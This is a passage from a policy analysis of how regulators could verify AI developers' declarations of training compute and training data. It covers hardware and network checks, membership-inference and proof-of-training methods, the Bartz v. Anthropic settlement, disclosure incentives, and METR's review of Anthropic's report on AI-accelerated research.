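Shavit's scheme tries to close this gap by having the chips keep their own records. At random moments, perhaps once every ten days on average, each chip saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory and stores a fingerprint of it. Inspectors later pick chips at random, check them for tampering and ask the developer for a training transcript that accounts for each snapshot. If no transcript accounts for a snapshot, that suggests an undeclared run.

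If inspections take place once every *T* days, the number of chips to inspect each time is at least

*s* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *m*), where *m* = (*H* / *aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*fT*)).

Here *p* is the chance of detection the verifier wants, *H* is the compute of the run, *a* is the compute one chip can do in a day, *C* is the number of chips the developer owns and *f* is the average number of snapshots per chip per day. The fraction *H*/*aTC* is the smallest share of the chips that could have done the run in *T* days. Multiplying it by the chance that a chip saved at least one snapshot gives *m*, the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds the evidence.

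For example, a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take a single H100 at least 115,000 days. A developer with 100,000 of these chips has 3 million chip-days a month, so at least 3.8 per cent of its chips must have taken part. About 95 per cent of those will have saved a snapshot, which makes *m* about 3.6 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding a snapshot from the run, inspectors must check 63 chips a month.

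Shavit gives these yearly totals for a 90 per cent chance of detection. A dash means the developer has too few chips for such a run.

| Compute of the run | Developer owns 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | – | – | 58 |

Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so a single person could cover the developer with 100,000 chips. Searching a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Faster chips increase the work, because each run then uses fewer chips.

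A snapshot proves a violation only if the chip saved it after the run had passed the limit, so the 90 per cent figure applies only to runs at least twice as large as *H*. To be equally sure of catching runs at the limit, the verifier would have to set *H* at half the limit and inspect about twice as many chips.

The labour would be cheap, but chips would also need tamper-resistant firmware (built-in control software) that saves the snapshots. Shavit found no simple way for the firmware to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so the verifier would have to exempt some chips at first.

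### Signed reports from the hardware

A chip could instead sign a statement of what it ran. A chip with secure boot loads only approved control software, which could issue a certificate for every job. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes a related design with a separate processor in a tamper-proof case. This processor would count operations without counting any twice, and could help prove that certain operations did not happen.

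In theory, hardware reports could be used to check the declared figure and detect undeclared work on known chips, both with little error. Chips that need regular permission to keep working could extend these checks to undeclared data centres, but whoever grants the permission could then switch off a country's or company's AI.

People keep breaking these security features. Baker and colleagues describe how a graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified Intel security module in 2020, and they cite a count of 55 vulnerabilities that became known in 2024 in related Intel and AMD technology. Engineers often can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

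The UK's AI Security Institute has already tried some of the technology in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety tests without exposing confidential information. Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be vulnerable to a determined state. Shavit thought remote reports might be enough to deter most developers, which would help a regulator that deals only with companies.

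*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that secure hardware is fast but requires trust in the manufacturer. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, don't require that trust. In 2023, Shavit judged them far too inefficient for the largest training runs, and in November 2026 *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* still treated their inefficiency as the problem to solve.

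### Watching the network

Verifiers who don't trust the chips can instead monitor the data entering and leaving a data centre. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting a device on every external connection. The device calculates short fingerprints of all the data that passes and gives the verifier only those fingerprints. The verifier later chooses some at random, and the developer must produce the matching data in a secure facility and show that declared work accounts for it.

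The 96 per cent in the formula above comes from this proposal. It is the chance of finding a false record when one in a thousand is false, not the chance of catching a secret training run. The device monitors only what enters and leaves the building, so its main effect is making it hard to get the results of undeclared work out. Some information could still get out undetected, mainly because a verifier can't yet reproduce a model's outputs exactly.

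Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers, plus a smaller sum for parts. They think the design would suit data centres with more than 100,000 chips. The components exist, but nobody has yet tested the whole system. It also depends on guards or cameras to ensure that there is no other connection.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) proposes combining network monitoring with recomputation. The developer's side and the verifier's side would each bring computers they trust, repeat the sampled work, and compare results under controls that protect confidential information. The system is meant to be quick for engineers to add to existing data centres. Cankaya wrote the June 2026 working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned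 with the dangers of advanced AI. It is a proposal for other researchers to criticise and does not report a trial.

### Measuring power

Electricity meters could help reveal undeclared work in a known data centre. The verifier estimates how much computing the chips did and subtracts what the developer declared, a method Baker and colleagues call compute accounting.

Suppose a developer declares a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the meters show that its H100s were active for 13.9 million chip-hours. If the chips achieved 40 per cent of their peak speed, the run accounts for all of this time. But if the verifier assumes that a well-run data centre achieves 50 per cent, the run accounts for only 11.1 million hours. The other 2.8 million hours would be enough for 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or half the EU's threshold. The verifier can't tell from the meters whether the developer is inefficient or has left some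 compute out of its declaration.

Compute accounting can also make overstatement harmful. If a developer overstates the compute used in a declared run, the excess can hide time the chips spent on something else. A verifier that compares totals therefore has to check for overstatement as well as understatement.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines what a tamper-proof power meter could show. The operator still controls the work, the number formats and the chips' clock speeds, all of which affect how many operations the chips perform with a given amount of electricity. The paper has to assume that the declared work ran, because a power reading can't confirm it. A meter is therefore of little use without another check, such as recomputation.

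A few standard meters can measure an entire data centre. Measuring each chip is more accurate but may require changes to the server design. The meters are ready, but the methods for interpreting their readings are not. Any alarm threshold also involves the trade-off, described in the first section, between false accusations and missed lies.

### Satellite images and chip sales

None of these instruments can find a data centre that nobody knows about. Satellite images may reveal a large new building with heavy-duty power and cooling equipment, but not what its computers are doing. Baker and colleagues treat such images and other public information as a useful supplement to stronger checks.

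Chip sales give a rough idea of how much computing power a company could have. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. A developer needs about 3,200 H100s, less than 0.1 per cent of that total, to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed. Sales estimates are probably too imprecise to show that so few chips are missing. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the level that David Sacks attributed to leading models, would need about 320,000 chips, which would be much harder to overlook.

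Tracking individual chips would be more precise. Inspectors would confirm the location and owner of randomly chosen chips, from manufacture until the chips are retired. Shavit considers this feasible because only a few companies make the most advanced chips. But hundreds of thousands had already been sold by 2023, and governments may be unable to locate many of them.

### People who know

Employees may notice a false declaration that no instrument would detect. Large AI projects involve hundreds of people, and staff at suppliers may know about undeclared data centres. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to introduce, but can't say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

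Money can encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that their information helps to impose. A regulator that imposes no fines would have to fund such rewards from another source.

### What correction can reach

| Check | Wrong figure for a declared run | Undeclared work in a known data centre | Undeclared data centre | Readiness in late 2026 |
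|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and cloud records | Large errors only | If the records are complete | Only with a register of chips | Available, apart from the register |
| Recomputation | Yes, for logged steps | No | No | Tested on small models |
| Chip snapshots and inspections | With recomputation | Yes, for large runs | No | Design only |
| Signed hardware reports | Yes, if secure | Yes, if secure | Only if chips need permission to run | Partly available, security doubtful |
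| Network monitoring | With recomputation | Partly | No | Design only |
| Power meters | No | Large amounts only | No | Meters available, analysis unfinished |
| Satellite images and chip sales | No | No | Very large sites only | Available |
| Employees | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Available |

Even with every check in place, a regulator could miss work done on chips it doesn't know about, and undeclared work too small to distinguish from measurement error.

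To correct a false report, the regulator also needs the true figure, which recomputation and complete records can supply. An unexplained snapshot or 2.8 million unexplained chip-hours only show that something may be missing. The regulator could count all unexplained time as training unless the developer proved otherwise. That would give a dishonest developer a reason to open its records, though an honest but inefficient one might be given duties it doesn't owe.

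Suppose that the duties cost €10 million and that a developer caught lying only has to correct its report and meet them. If the regulator catches 95 per cent of false figures for declared runs, understating a run saves the developer €500,000 on average. If it catches 60 per cent of undeclared runs in known data centres, leaving one out saves €4 million on average. If it catches 10 per cent of undeclared runs in hidden data centres, hiding the data centre as well saves €9 million on average. Catching 99 per cent of false figures for declared runs, instead of 95 per cent, would make no difference to a developer that could hide its data centre.

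But hiding a run also costs money, and this cost can partly replace a penalty. At €2 per chip-hour, the computing for a run at the EU's threshold costs about €14 million. If secrecy raised that by more than about two-thirds, it would cost the developer more than the €9 million saved by avoiding the duties. Registering chips and questioning cloud companies' customers can therefore deter hiding by making it more expensive, even if they rarely expose anyone. If the duties cost €50 million, however, secrecy would have to more than quadruple the cost of computing before honesty became cheaper. Correction without a penalty is therefore much better suited to light duties than to heavy ones.

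## Training-data declarations: which false statements can be detected

A compute declaration is a single number, so a regulator that finds the right number can replace the wrong one. A data declaration describes categories and sources, and its faults are usually omissions. If a developer lists a web crawl and a licensed news archive but leaves out a library of pirated books, every item on the list is still accurate.

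A verifier may have to test three claims. The first, usually an author's accusation, is that the developer used a particular dataset. The second, usually the developer's reply, is that it did not. The third is that the developer's list of training data is complete.

### Showing that a developer used a text

An author who has access only to the finished model can try membership inference. Language models usually give higher probabilities to text from their training data, so the author compares the probabilities that the suspect model gives to the disputed text with those from a reference model trained without that text. The comparison matters because some texts are easy for any model to predict.

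The difference in scores between texts inside and outside the training data is usually small. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tests one of the strongest versions of the method by training more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Under ordinary training conditions, the method scored a text from the training data higher than one from outside it less than 70 per cent of the time. For the largest model the figure was 55 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

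In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested the method under better conditions than any real accuser would have. They repeated a late, 50-billion-token stage of training for the open model OLMo 2 1B, inserting one document chosen at random from each of 7,814 matched pairs. The model from the original run served as a nearly perfect reference because its training differed only in the inserted documents.

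Even so, with false accusations limited to 1 per cent of unused documents, the basic test caught only 3.8 per cent of new documents inserted once, and a refined version caught 8.8 per cent. Repetition made detection much easier. The basic test caught about 79 per cent of papers inserted eight times, although that figure rests on only about 100 pairs.

Suppose an authors' association tests 100,000 documents, and a developer trained on 200 of them once each. The basic test would correctly flag about 8 of those 200 and wrongly flag about 998 of the others, so a regulator couldn't correct a declaration on that evidence.

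Whole collections are easier to test because many faint signals add up. With the nearly perfect reference, Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a model was trained on a collection, at a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. With a published copy of the model from before the late training stage, they needed 87 pairs. A regulator could demand such a copy from a developer, and a newspaper would have more than enough articles for the test.

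The harder part is finding comparable documents that the developer certainly did not use. In the experiment, scientific papers that nobody had inserted also became easier for the model to predict, because it had seen many similar papers. This effect was almost twice as large as the effect of inserting a paper. An accuser with poorly matched documents could therefore mistake a document's similarity to the training data for evidence that it was used. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes generating the comparison texts artificially and presents the method as a tool for copyright lawsuits.

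Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) object in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody outside the company can establish the rate of false accusations for a commercial model. An outsider would need to know how the same model would behave without the disputed text. Even an author's unpublished drafts are a poor comparison, because other people may have quoted the published version.

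One recommended approach is to plant evidence in advance. A news site could add a random nine-digit number to each article and later compare the probability the model assigns to that number with the probabilities of the alternatives. If the true number is among the 1,000 most probable of the billion possibilities, the chance of this happening by coincidence is at most one in a million. Publishers can also watermark their texts, or try to make the model reproduce long passages word for word. Planted numbers and watermarks can't help detect training on books that developers have already copied.

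### Showing that a developer did not use a dataset

If a test finds no sign of use, the developer may still have used the dataset. In *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) tried an existing test on five datasets they had included in a model's training, and the test detected only two.

PRISM is a method for finding positive evidence that a dataset was absent from a model's training data. Models tend to give similar rankings of how hard the documents in a collection are to predict, and training on the collection disturbs a model's ranking. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, two models that had not been trained on a set of Wikipedia texts scored 0.84. After one of them was trained on the texts, the score fell to 0.25.

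The verifier starts with a reference model that is older than the dataset. It trains a copy of this model on the dataset while also training it to imitate the suspect model. If the suspect model's ranking is clearly closer to the reference model's than to the trained copy's, the developer probably didn't use the dataset.

PRISM correctly cleared models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters of using eight datasets, and did not clear a model that had trained on all eight. But the result depended on the reference model. With a smaller one of 160 million parameters, PRISM wrongly cleared the trained model on three of the four datasets that Shetty and colleagues tried. PRISM also assumes that the developer used all of a dataset or none of it. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025), which tests whether a dataset was used by examining only the model's written answers, has a similar weakness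 and fails when the developer used less than half of a collection.

A verifier with access to the training data can search it. Before their experiment, Banaei and colleagues searched all of OLMo's published training data, about 8.3 terabytes, for passages of at least 40 words that matched their documents, and replaced 156 documents that overlapped. Such a search can miss paraphrases, and it covers only the data that the developer hands over.

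### Showing that a list is complete

To check for omissions, a verifier needs evidence from the training run itself. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced proof-of-training-data, in which the developer hands over the kind of training transcript described in the previous section. The method has three steps.

1. A formula turns the entire dataset into a random seed, which fixes the model's initial weights and the order of the data. Changing even one character changes the order, so the developer can't easily invent another dataset that fits the same model.
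2. The verifier takes a sample of the data from each segment of the run and checks whether the model's predictions of it improved most at the point where the developer claims to have used it.
3. The verifier repeats the training for any segment that looks suspicious.

The measure in the second step is

memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on the sampled text.

It normally jumps just after the model has trained on the sample. With a 1 per cent sample, these new tests use about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training, not counting any repeated segments. In experiments on a model with 124 million parameters, they could detect that a developer had skipped as little as 5 per cent of the data it claimed to have used in a segment.

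Omissions from the list are harder to catch, because the verifier can't sample text it doesn't know about. Repeating a segment of the training run would expose the extra data, but only if the verifier picks the right segment. Choi and colleagues found that a large addition to one segment made the weights change suspiciously fast. A modest addition to a few segments would go undetected, and they concede that their method "cannot yet detect copyright violations".

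The fingerprints in Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* reduce this gap because they cover the data and weights at every training step. In the largest test, on a model with 2 billion parameters, recording the fingerprints slowed training by at most 19 per cent and increased memory use by at most 11 per cent. A verifier that repeated 1 per cent of the steps almost always detected undeclared data when there was enough of it to affect the model meaningfully.

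Small additions of undeclared text can still go undetected. If the verifier repeats a random 1 per cent of training steps and the developer put undeclared text into ten steps, the chance of catching it is only about 10 per cent. In the OLMo run, ten steps covered 21 million tokens, or about 200 books of 100,000 tokens each. Repeating 10 per cent of steps would raise the chance to 65 per cent but take ten times as much compute.

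A regulator might also compare the declared amount of data with the compute used, since training on more data takes more operations, but this check could miss large omissions. If a developer trained on 5 trillion tokens and left 700 billion of them out of its declaration, the equivalent of seven million books of 100,000 tokens each, the expected compute would change by only 14 per cent, well within the 30 per cent error that the European Commission accepts in a compute estimate.

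Even a perfect transcript covers only one training run. A developer could train a first model on pirated books, use it to generate new text, and train a second model on that text. The second model's list of training data would be complete without mentioning the books.

### Checking data without publishing it

Auditors can use cryptography to check a dataset without reading it. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the contents of the dataset without revealing them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can then ask questions about the data, such as how many documents came from a particular website, and the developer proves that its answers are correct.

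In principle, a proof of the whole training run would also rule out undeclared data, which none of the statistical tests can do. But such proofs are slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a fairly small image network. At that speed, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' small language model would take about half a year. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes fine-tuning as a more natural place to start, because the developer can leave most of the model fixed and prove only the changes to a small added part.

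In the method of Liang and colleagues, the developer commits to the finished model, the auditor chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them, without having to prove how it was trained. Proving the main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. An auditor could use this to test a model on a passage from a novel without seeing the weights. The proof would guarantee the model's score, but the auditor would still have to infer from the score whether the developer had trained on the novel, and this membership inference is prone to error.

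A proof also can't establish where a dataset came from. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes that the dataset is authentic and notes that earlier work on proofs of training does too. A developer could therefore label pirated books as licensed before committing to them and still produce a valid proof.

Confidential inspection is the more practical option for now. Choi and colleagues suggest using computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection. The developer would give the verifier fingerprints of its data in advance and bring the full data only to those computers. An inspector using them could search for titles, count websites and ask for the contracts behind any material the developer says is licensed. Baker and colleagues also suggest interviewing staff separately, because their accounts may conflict. How well this works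 depends on how well people can lie.

### What a lawsuit found

American lawsuits already include a kind of inspection called discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. Three authors used it against Anthropic in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, a copyright case begun in 2024. The court found that the company had pirated over seven million copies of books.

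The details came largely from internal records. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification*, an Anthropic co-founder downloaded 196,640 books from a pirate library in early 2021 to avoid the trouble of paying for them. The court's *Order on Fair Use* quotes a document saying that the company had become "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", though the company kept the books. A public statement that Anthropic trained its models on "publicly available text" would have revealed none of this.

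The records were also precise enough to identify individual books. For two of the pirate libraries, Anthropic had downloaded catalogues with titles, authors and ISBNs. The parties agreed on a list of 482,460 works that met the conditions for compensation, including timely registration with the US Copyright Office. Text scraped from the web rarely comes with such a catalogue.

Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work before costs. The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026 in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). By then the owners of 91.3 per cent of the works had claimed their share. Several people have appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

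Pearl Cohen's *Federal Court Approves $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* reports that the authors' lawyers put in $27.1 million of work at their usual rates and spent another $2.6 million. The total is about $62 for each work on the list. It covers the whole case, not just discovery, and leaves out Anthropic's own lawyers. The court awarded the authors' lawyers $101.6 million in fees because they had taken the risk of losing. Few people could pay for such a check unless they expected large damages.

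The case was also slow to inform the public, since some filings remained sealed until January 2026. The settlement covers books that Anthropic downloaded, whether or not it later trained a model on each of them, whereas a training-data declaration concerns the data used for training.

### How the wording of a duty limits the check

Whether an omission makes a declaration false depends on what the law requires the developer to disclose. Suppose a developer trains a model on a large web crawl, a licensed news archive and 200,000 pirated books. It has also downloaded a second pirate library but never used it.

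| The law asks for | The developer answers | Is the answer false? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories of content | Web pages, news and books | No | Nothing to settle |
| The main sources | The web crawl and the news archive | Perhaps not, if the books are a small share | The size of each source |
| Every dataset used in training | The web crawl and the news archive | Yes | The full training data or a transcript |
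| Every dataset acquired | The web crawl, the news archive and the first pirate library | Yes | Download and storage records |

A regulator can correct only the last two answers with confidence. The EU and California ask for answers closer to the first two. The EU also asks for a list of the top 10% of websites, which is more precise because an inspector with the data could count the websites and show that one was missing.

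A more detailed duty therefore makes more lies detectable. It also gives a developer with something to hide more reason to lie.

### When a correction invites a lawsuit

Suppose a developer has left 10,000 copyrighted books out of its summary, and the regulator promises not to punish anyone who corrects a mistake. If the developer publishes a corrected list, the books' owners can sue. At the *Bartz* settlement's rate of $3,000 per book, it would owe them $30 million. If it stays silent and has a 10 per cent chance of being found out, its expected payment is $3 million.

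The regulator's promise does not affect these claims, because they belong to other people. By the formula in the threshold model, the regulator would need a fine of $270 million to make honesty cheaper than a false declaration through fines alone. A maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover reaches that amount only for a company with a turnover of at least $9 billion. The settlement rate may understate the risk, since US courts can award up to $150,000 per work.

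Developers have reason to expect one disclosure to lead to another claim. The *BitTorrent dispute letter* (2025) shows that, while the *Bartz* settlement was awaiting approval, music publishers suing Anthropic demanded the documents it had already given the authors in that case. Anthropic offered the unredacted legal arguments and the data from two pirate libraries. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fights to Shield CEO, Piracy Data in AI Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that Anthropic also asked the judge to stop the publishers from making the pirate-library data public, arguing that they wanted to turn their case into "Bartz II".

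Privacy creates the same problem. If a corrected list names a patient forum, the forum's members may complain to a data protection authority, which is not bound by the AI regulator's promise.

Rights holders can reply that a developer that copied their work owes them money whether or not it admits doing so. On this view, a rule that spares developers from paying when they report honestly leaves rights holders unpaid.

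### Confidential filing and limited immunity

As a compromise, developers could file a full list with the regulator and publish only a summary. The regulator could then inspect the data and correct the list without starting a lawsuit. Authors would object that the state was withholding evidence of a wrong against them. Developers might not trust the arrangement unless the law also prevented courts from ordering the list's release. American courts tend to favour openness, and in *Bartz* the *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026) began from the public's right to know.

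The regulator could instead let authors ask about their own works. An author would submit an ISBN and receive a yes or no, which a system like ZkAudit could eventually prove correct. This would keep the rest of the list secret, but every "yes" would still support a claim. Judging by the share of works claimed in *Bartz*, most owners would use the service if somebody told them about it.

A law could also offer limited immunity. In its weakest form, nobody could use a developer's declaration as evidence in court, but authors could still sue using other evidence. Authors would object that the declaration shows where to look, so a developer could file early to make the most damaging facts unusable. Developers would worry that authors would use the declaration to find other evidence.

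A stronger form would set a lower price for works that a developer declares voluntarily. At $750 per work, the usual minimum for damages in US copyright cases, the 10,000 books would cost $7.5 million instead of $30 million, still more than the $3 million the developer expects to pay if it hides them. For declaring the books to cost no more than hiding them, the regulator would need a fine of $45 million, or the price would have to fall to $300 per work.

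At $300, authors as a group would receive as much on average as if the developer hid its use of their books and had a 10 per cent chance of being caught. They could still object that the law let developers buy their work without permission, at a tenth of the settlement price. Companies that had paid for licences would also have a grievance. Developers that hid their use of books would lose the discount, and withholding a reward counts as a punishment in the strict sense.

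The *Bartz* settlement suggests some limits for such a scheme. The authors gave up only claims about past copying of the listed works. They kept their claims over anything Anthropic's models had written and over anything the company did from 25 August 2025 onwards. A similar cut-off date in a law would stop developers from copying more books because they expect another discount.

Even on those terms, the court received 54 objections or comments, some from people whose works were not on the list. The owners of 1,802 works opted out and so kept their right to sue. A law that set a compulsory price would take that choice away. If the law let owners opt out, those most likely to sue could still sue developers.

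## How organisations have reported when checks or penalties were weak

Most public evidence about AI developers concerns what they don't disclose. Anyone can see that a company has published no compute figure, but showing that a published figure is false usually requires access to its records.

### What AI companies leave out

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company earns a point for each specified piece of information it discloses about its main model or its practices. Twenty indicators concern training data and nine concern compute. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

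The fall in the average is hard to interpret, because the team rewrote the indicators and scored some companies for the first time. Among companies in both editions, Mistral lost 37 points and Meta 29, but Amazon lost only two. Some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before, which is a clearer sign of retreat. AI21 Labs reported a training compute of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. The 2024 figure was about a seventeenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties, so AI21 was probably not trying to avoid them.

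A company that hasn't published information may not have refused to provide it. For the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, in 2023, researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, with no threat of a fine. The companies scored in 2023 published new information on 16.6 indicators on average, and several disclosed for the first time how many operations they had used in training.

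The effect of asking companies for reports may not last, though. Fourteen companies sent reports in 2024. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), only seven of the 13 companies in the next edition sent one, and the team had to compile the other six, including those for Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. They may have been more open to begin with, or just known where to find the answers.

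Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than the others, but mostly on matters such as usage policies. The difference is therefore only weak evidence that the code's benefits encourage companies to reveal their compute or data. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to seek a high one.

The index measures disclosure and does not audit the answers. A company could earn the same point for publishing a false compute figure as for publishing the true one, and would earn none for publishing no figure.

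Counts of large models are similarly limited as a check on what developers report. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed had passed 10²⁵ FLOP. It had to estimate the compute of many of them from clues such as chip count or model size. A regulator could use such a count to judge how many notifications to expect. But there is nothing to check when a developer has published no figure, and a rough estimate would expose only a large error in a published one.

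A company that publishes nothing may still report to a regulator. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers 13 organisations, warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly lead to information being shared privately. For example, developers send the EU's compute notifications to the Commission, so a public index can't measure how many comply.

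### Vague answers to new laws

The EU required developers of new models to publish summaries of their training content, starting a year before the Commission could impose fines. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), written during that year, sets out a framework for judging the summaries and makes recommendations to developers and the AI Office. The official template is a six-page form, so a reader can spot a blank or uninformative answer, but would need the data or a training transcript to tell whether a developer has left out a source.

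California's AB 2013 gives developers even more discretion over what they disclose. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law requires "high-level" information without defining the term. The wiki article *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* cites a report from the business news site PYMNTS, published three weeks after the law took effect, with a headline about developers avoiding details in their first disclosures.

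If developers did answer vaguely, that is largely what the theory predicts, because a vague answer can hardly be false and avoids most of the risk of a lawsuit.

### An evaluator inside Anthropic

In one case from late 2026, a developer's public statements can be compared more closely with its own records. The case concerns the pace of research, not compute or training data. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development. The company can meet it by observing or expecting twice as much progress in a year as it would otherwise have made, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

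Anthropic published a risk report in August, covering models up to 15 July. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentator's account of the two versions, reports that in the private one Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, and then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

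METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", although the latter was literally true. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

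| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic publishes its risk report |
| 12 August to 29 October | METR examines internal data and interviews staff |
| 26 October | Anthropic's filing to sell shares warns that it may notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | An amended filing adds that this has already happened in the past, and says that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
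| 5 November | METR publishes its review of the August report and a wider assessment |
| 9 November | Anthropic's document on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, says that the company doesn't consider this model to have met the threshold, though it is uncertain |
| 10 November | A second amendment says that Anthropic has met the threshold |

The dates of the filings come from *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), which compared the three versions. The dates don't show that METR caused the change. Three days before METR published anything, Anthropic had warned that it might soon meet the threshold. But METR had been working inside the company since August, so its questions could have influenced Anthropic before METR's reports came out. Both organisations were also looking at much the same data.

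METR and Anthropic also gave different grounds. METR estimated an acceleration that had already happened, whereas Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. As Zinner notes, the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

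METR's wider assessment found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. It interviewed about 15 employees and had no direct access to the unreleased models.

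The range was so wide that a careful verifier could not have replaced Anthropic's "less than two" with a single correct number. It could only have said that the wording left out a doubt the company had recorded privately. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the evidence less cautiously than some of her colleagues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her as concluding from their report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

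Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic withheld much of the evidence. METR's evaluators state in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted most of what they had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said many of its conclusions matched his own.

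No authority fined Anthropic, and its later statement was franker than its earlier one. This does not prove that checking works without punishment, because Anthropic made the later statement in a document for investors, who can sue a company over a materially misleading prospectus. Such lawsuits are a much larger threat than the $1 million that California can seek for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A company selling shares may also have less reason to play down its speed.

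The obligations were also fairly light. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record critical development work, search it for security threats and assess its models more systematically, but it has not committed to stop training. In the threshold model, a developer has little reason to hide a fact that does it little harm. Anthropic also wrote the threshold itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists a revised threshold for automated research among recent changes to its policy.

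Finally, Anthropic invited the check, which a company with more to hide might not have done. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praises the company for volunteering alarming information, assuming it was not silently omitting the worst.

### Who controls the verifier

The terms of METR's work with Anthropic have varied by task. For an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement and drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covered another part of the August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions. For the assessments in November, METR could tell readers whenever a redaction mattered.

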